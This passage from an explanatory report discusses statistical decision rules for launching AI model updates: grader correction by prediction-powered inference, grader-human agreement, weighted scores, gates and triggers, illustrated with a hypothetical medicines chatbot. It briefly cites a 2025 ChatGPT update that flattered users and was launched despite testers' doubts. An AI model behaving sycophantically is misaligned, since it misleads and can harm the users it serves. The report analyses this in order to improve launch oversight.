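| | Pharmacists say unsafe | Pharmacists say safe | Total |
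|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 31 | 11 | 42 |
| Grader does not flag | 39 | 919 | 958 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

In the checked sample, the grader flags 4.2% of answers, while the pharmacists find 7.0% unsafe, so the grader's rate is 2.8 percentage points too low. Adding this difference to the grader's 4.0% rate for the large set gives a corrected estimate of 6.8%.

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In general,

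corrected estimate = average grade in the large set + average of (human verdict − grade) in the checked sample

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the checked sample. The grader and the pharmacists disagree about 50 of the 1,000 answers, or 5%, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[(0.05 − 0.028²)/1,000], or 1.4 points. The pharmacists' checks alone would give 7.0% with a margin of 1.6 points. The grader alone would give a much more precise estimate, 4.0% with a margin of 0.1 points, but it would almost certainly be wrong.

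The gain is modest, since the 100,000 machine grades narrow the margin about as much as 310 more pharmacist checks would. A more accurate grader would help more, but a less accurate one can widen the margin. If the grader and the pharmacists disagreed on 10% of the answers, the margin would be about two points, and the company would do better to ignore the grader. A later version of the method avoids this problem by weighting the grades according to the grader's accuracy. For the company's actual grader, that weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to 1.3 points.

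Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human checks. A company whose newest model is also its best grader will often be in this position.

The checked answers must be a random sample of the answers the company wants to know about. If pharmacists check only the answers that users complained about, the correction applies only to those answers. The company also needs a new sample for each version, because the grader's errors may change. In Kenya, where the automated graders' ratings showed a larger benefit from the tool than the physicians' ratings did, a correction based only on clinicians without the tool would not have removed that difference.

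### How well automated graders agree with people

When a fault is rare, agreement can be high even if the grader misses most cases. The grader in the example matches the pharmacists' judgements on 95% of answers but misses 39 of the 70 unsafe ones. A grader that never flagged anything would match on 93%. An operator should therefore check the share of faults the grader finds (44% here) and the share of its flags that are correct (74%).

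An automated grader's agreement with people also needs to be compared with people's agreement with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had experts compare professional work by people and AI models. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, tested GPT-4.1 as a grader for *HealthBench*, a set of health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. It matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

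On these tasks, the graders were about as good as one additional human rater. That makes them useful for comparing models over thousands of answers, but their grade on any single answer is weak evidence. The comparison is also OpenAI's evaluation of its own graders, and matching another rater is a low standard when experts often disagree. Like the physicians who rated the Kenyan notes, both graders judged only written work.

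Automated evaluators do much worse at predicting what users will do. Li and colleagues compared Meta's engagement predictor with five other evaluators used at the company, some of them language models and some sets of rules. On 157 comparisons checked against A/B tests of engagement, Meta's predictor had an F1 score of 72.4%. The best of the other five scored 46.7%, although its scores came from screenshots and are approximate, and the worst scored zero. These five may still judge quality well, since an answer can be better without bringing users back. A team therefore cannot assume that a grader that agrees with experts will also predict engagement, or the reverse.

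### A weighted score

With a weighted score, the team adds up the weighted signals and launches the update if the total is high enough. This suits decisions about things that people are willing to trade, such as a slightly slower answer for a slightly better one. The weights should apply to the effects, not to their *z* values. The medicines update brings 0.2 more sessions per user and harms 0.002 more people per user, so on the best estimates there are 100 extra sessions for each additional person harmed. A manager will probably see the problem if asked to approve that exchange, but not if asked to approve "equal weights".

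When two measures reflect the same goal, there is a good reason to consider precision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies a company that has both an imprecise measure of what it wants and a precise proxy for it. He combines them as

score = *a* × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on the goal)

and chooses *a* to gain as much as possible on the goal over many experiments. The weight on the proxy should be larger if past experiments show that it moves closely with the goal. It should shrink as the experiment grows, because the company can then measure the goal itself.

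Chou applied this to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal. In experiments with fewer than about two million people per group, all the weight should go to clicks. At five million per group, the split is 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million, plays get about 90% of the weight. At every size, the expected gain from the blended score was higher than from plays alone and at least as high as from clicks alone.

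Using only the proxy becomes riskier as experiments grow. In a setting like Chou's main simulation, the true effects on the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. A team that launched every change that clearly raised the proxy would then launch about 28% of the changes with no effect on the goal if each group had 1,000 people, and about 45% if each had 20,000. Larger experiments detect smaller real effects on the proxy, and many of these occur without any effect on the goal.

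This method does not justify the equal-weight score for the medicines chatbot. If the number of sessions and harm have been unrelated in past updates, the number of sessions should get almost no weight as evidence about harm, however precisely the company counts it. The score can include sessions only as a benefit in their own right, and somebody has to justify how much they count against harm. The main flaw of a weighted score is that a large enough gain in one measure can offset any harm in another.

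### A gate

A gate blocks the launch if one measure fails, regardless of the results on the others. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures *guardrail metrics* and gives app crashes and customer service contacts as examples. A gate suits harms that no increase in usage would justify. But its effect depends on what counts as failure and how many people the company has measured. The table shows how often three kinds of gate would block each of two updates to the medicines chatbot, a harmless one that leaves harm at 1.0% and a harmful one that raises it to 1.2%.

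| The gate blocks if | Harmless update, 2,000 per group | Harmful update, 2,000 per group | Harmless update, 43,000 per group | Harmful update, 43,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm is higher at all | 50% | 73% | 50% | Over 99% |
| Measured harm is clearly higher (*z* above 1.96) | 2.5% | 9% | 2.5% | 80% |
| The 95% interval includes a rise of 0.2 points or more | 91% | 97.5% | 16% | 97.5% |

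With 2,000 people per group, no gate works well. The first blocks half of all harmless updates because of noise. The second lets through nine in ten harmful ones. The third is the safest because it requires evidence that an update is harmless, but it would also block nearly all improvements. With 43,000 people, the second and third become reasonable choices, and the third is better where harm is serious.

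Adding gates increases the number of false alarms. Ten independent gates of the second kind would together block 22% of harmless updates, and ten of the first kind would block all but about one in 1,000. Staff who see good updates blocked repeatedly are likely to ask for exceptions. Once exceptions are routine, a gate's result is just one factor weighed against others, with no fixed weights.

For very rare harms, even 43,000 people are too few, as the limits on Waymo's death rate showed, so almost any update to a medicines chatbot would pass a gate on deaths. The company could instead set the gate on a more frequent event that leads to the harm, such as answers that recommend a dangerous dose. These answers are still a proxy for injury, but a much more direct one than sessions. A gate also cannot block a harm that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy of OpenAI's model in April 2025.

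### A trigger

A weak signal used as a trigger starts an inquiry, and the decision depends on the inquiry's findings. This approach suits complaints, experts' doubts and outcome measures based on too few cases, which may be important without being conclusive.

Suppose the company investigates any update whose *z* for harm is above 0.5, as it is here, by following up another 43,000 people in each group. It blocks the update if the new data show clearly more harm. The company would investigate 54% of harmful updates like this one and 31% of harmless ones. It would block over 40% of the harmful updates and fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. The second gate in the table, with 2,000 people, blocks 9% of harmful updates and 2.5% of harmless ones. However, nearly a third of the harmless updates would need the large follow-up.

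This procedure still misses more than half of the harmful updates, mostly because the first sample is so small. Other triggers would help if they caught some of the updates it misses. A pharmacist's report of one dangerous answer could start an inquiry even when the survey shows nothing unusual. The inquiry can also cost much less than following up 86,000 people. Pharmacists could ask both versions the same question 50 times and compare the answers.

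A trigger for an inquiry fails if the inquiry never happens or has no consequences, as with the testers' doubts about the flattering ChatGPT update. A company should therefore decide beforehand who will investigate, how long they have, what result would settle the matter, and whether the launch will wait. Deciding whether to wait matters most when harm would be hard to undo, because if the launch goes ahead by default, a slow inquiry will finish too late to prevent the harm.

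Too many triggers are also a problem, because investigators who deal mostly with false alarms will probably examine each alarm less carefully. A company that dislikes a result may also repeat the test. If a check catches a harmful update 80% of the time, the update has a 20% chance of passing one attempt but a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. The company should combine the results of all the checks instead of using the most favourable one.

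### Comparing rules on past experiments

A company with many past experiments can calculate what each decision rule would have achieved. Chou, Gray and colleagues did this with 123 A/B tests at Netflix. They estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main business measure by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

The calculation has to allow for the *winner's curse*. A version that comes first in a test has often won partly by luck, so its measured gain overstates its real one. More experiments do not remove this error, because each winner is still partly lucky. Chou, Gray and colleagues divide the users of each experiment into several parts. They use the rule to choose a winner based on data from all the parts but one, measure the winner's gain in the remaining part, and repeat this, leaving out each part in turn. The luck that helped a version win then does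 not affect its measured gain.

The same comparison could include gates and triggers if the company records what each inquiry cost and what it found. But the result depends on the measure of success. If the company measured success by sessions alone, the best rule for the medicines chatbot would have no gate on harm, because a gate can only prevent launches that increase sessions. The company would have to include harm in the measure, which requires follow-up data on harm from its past updates.
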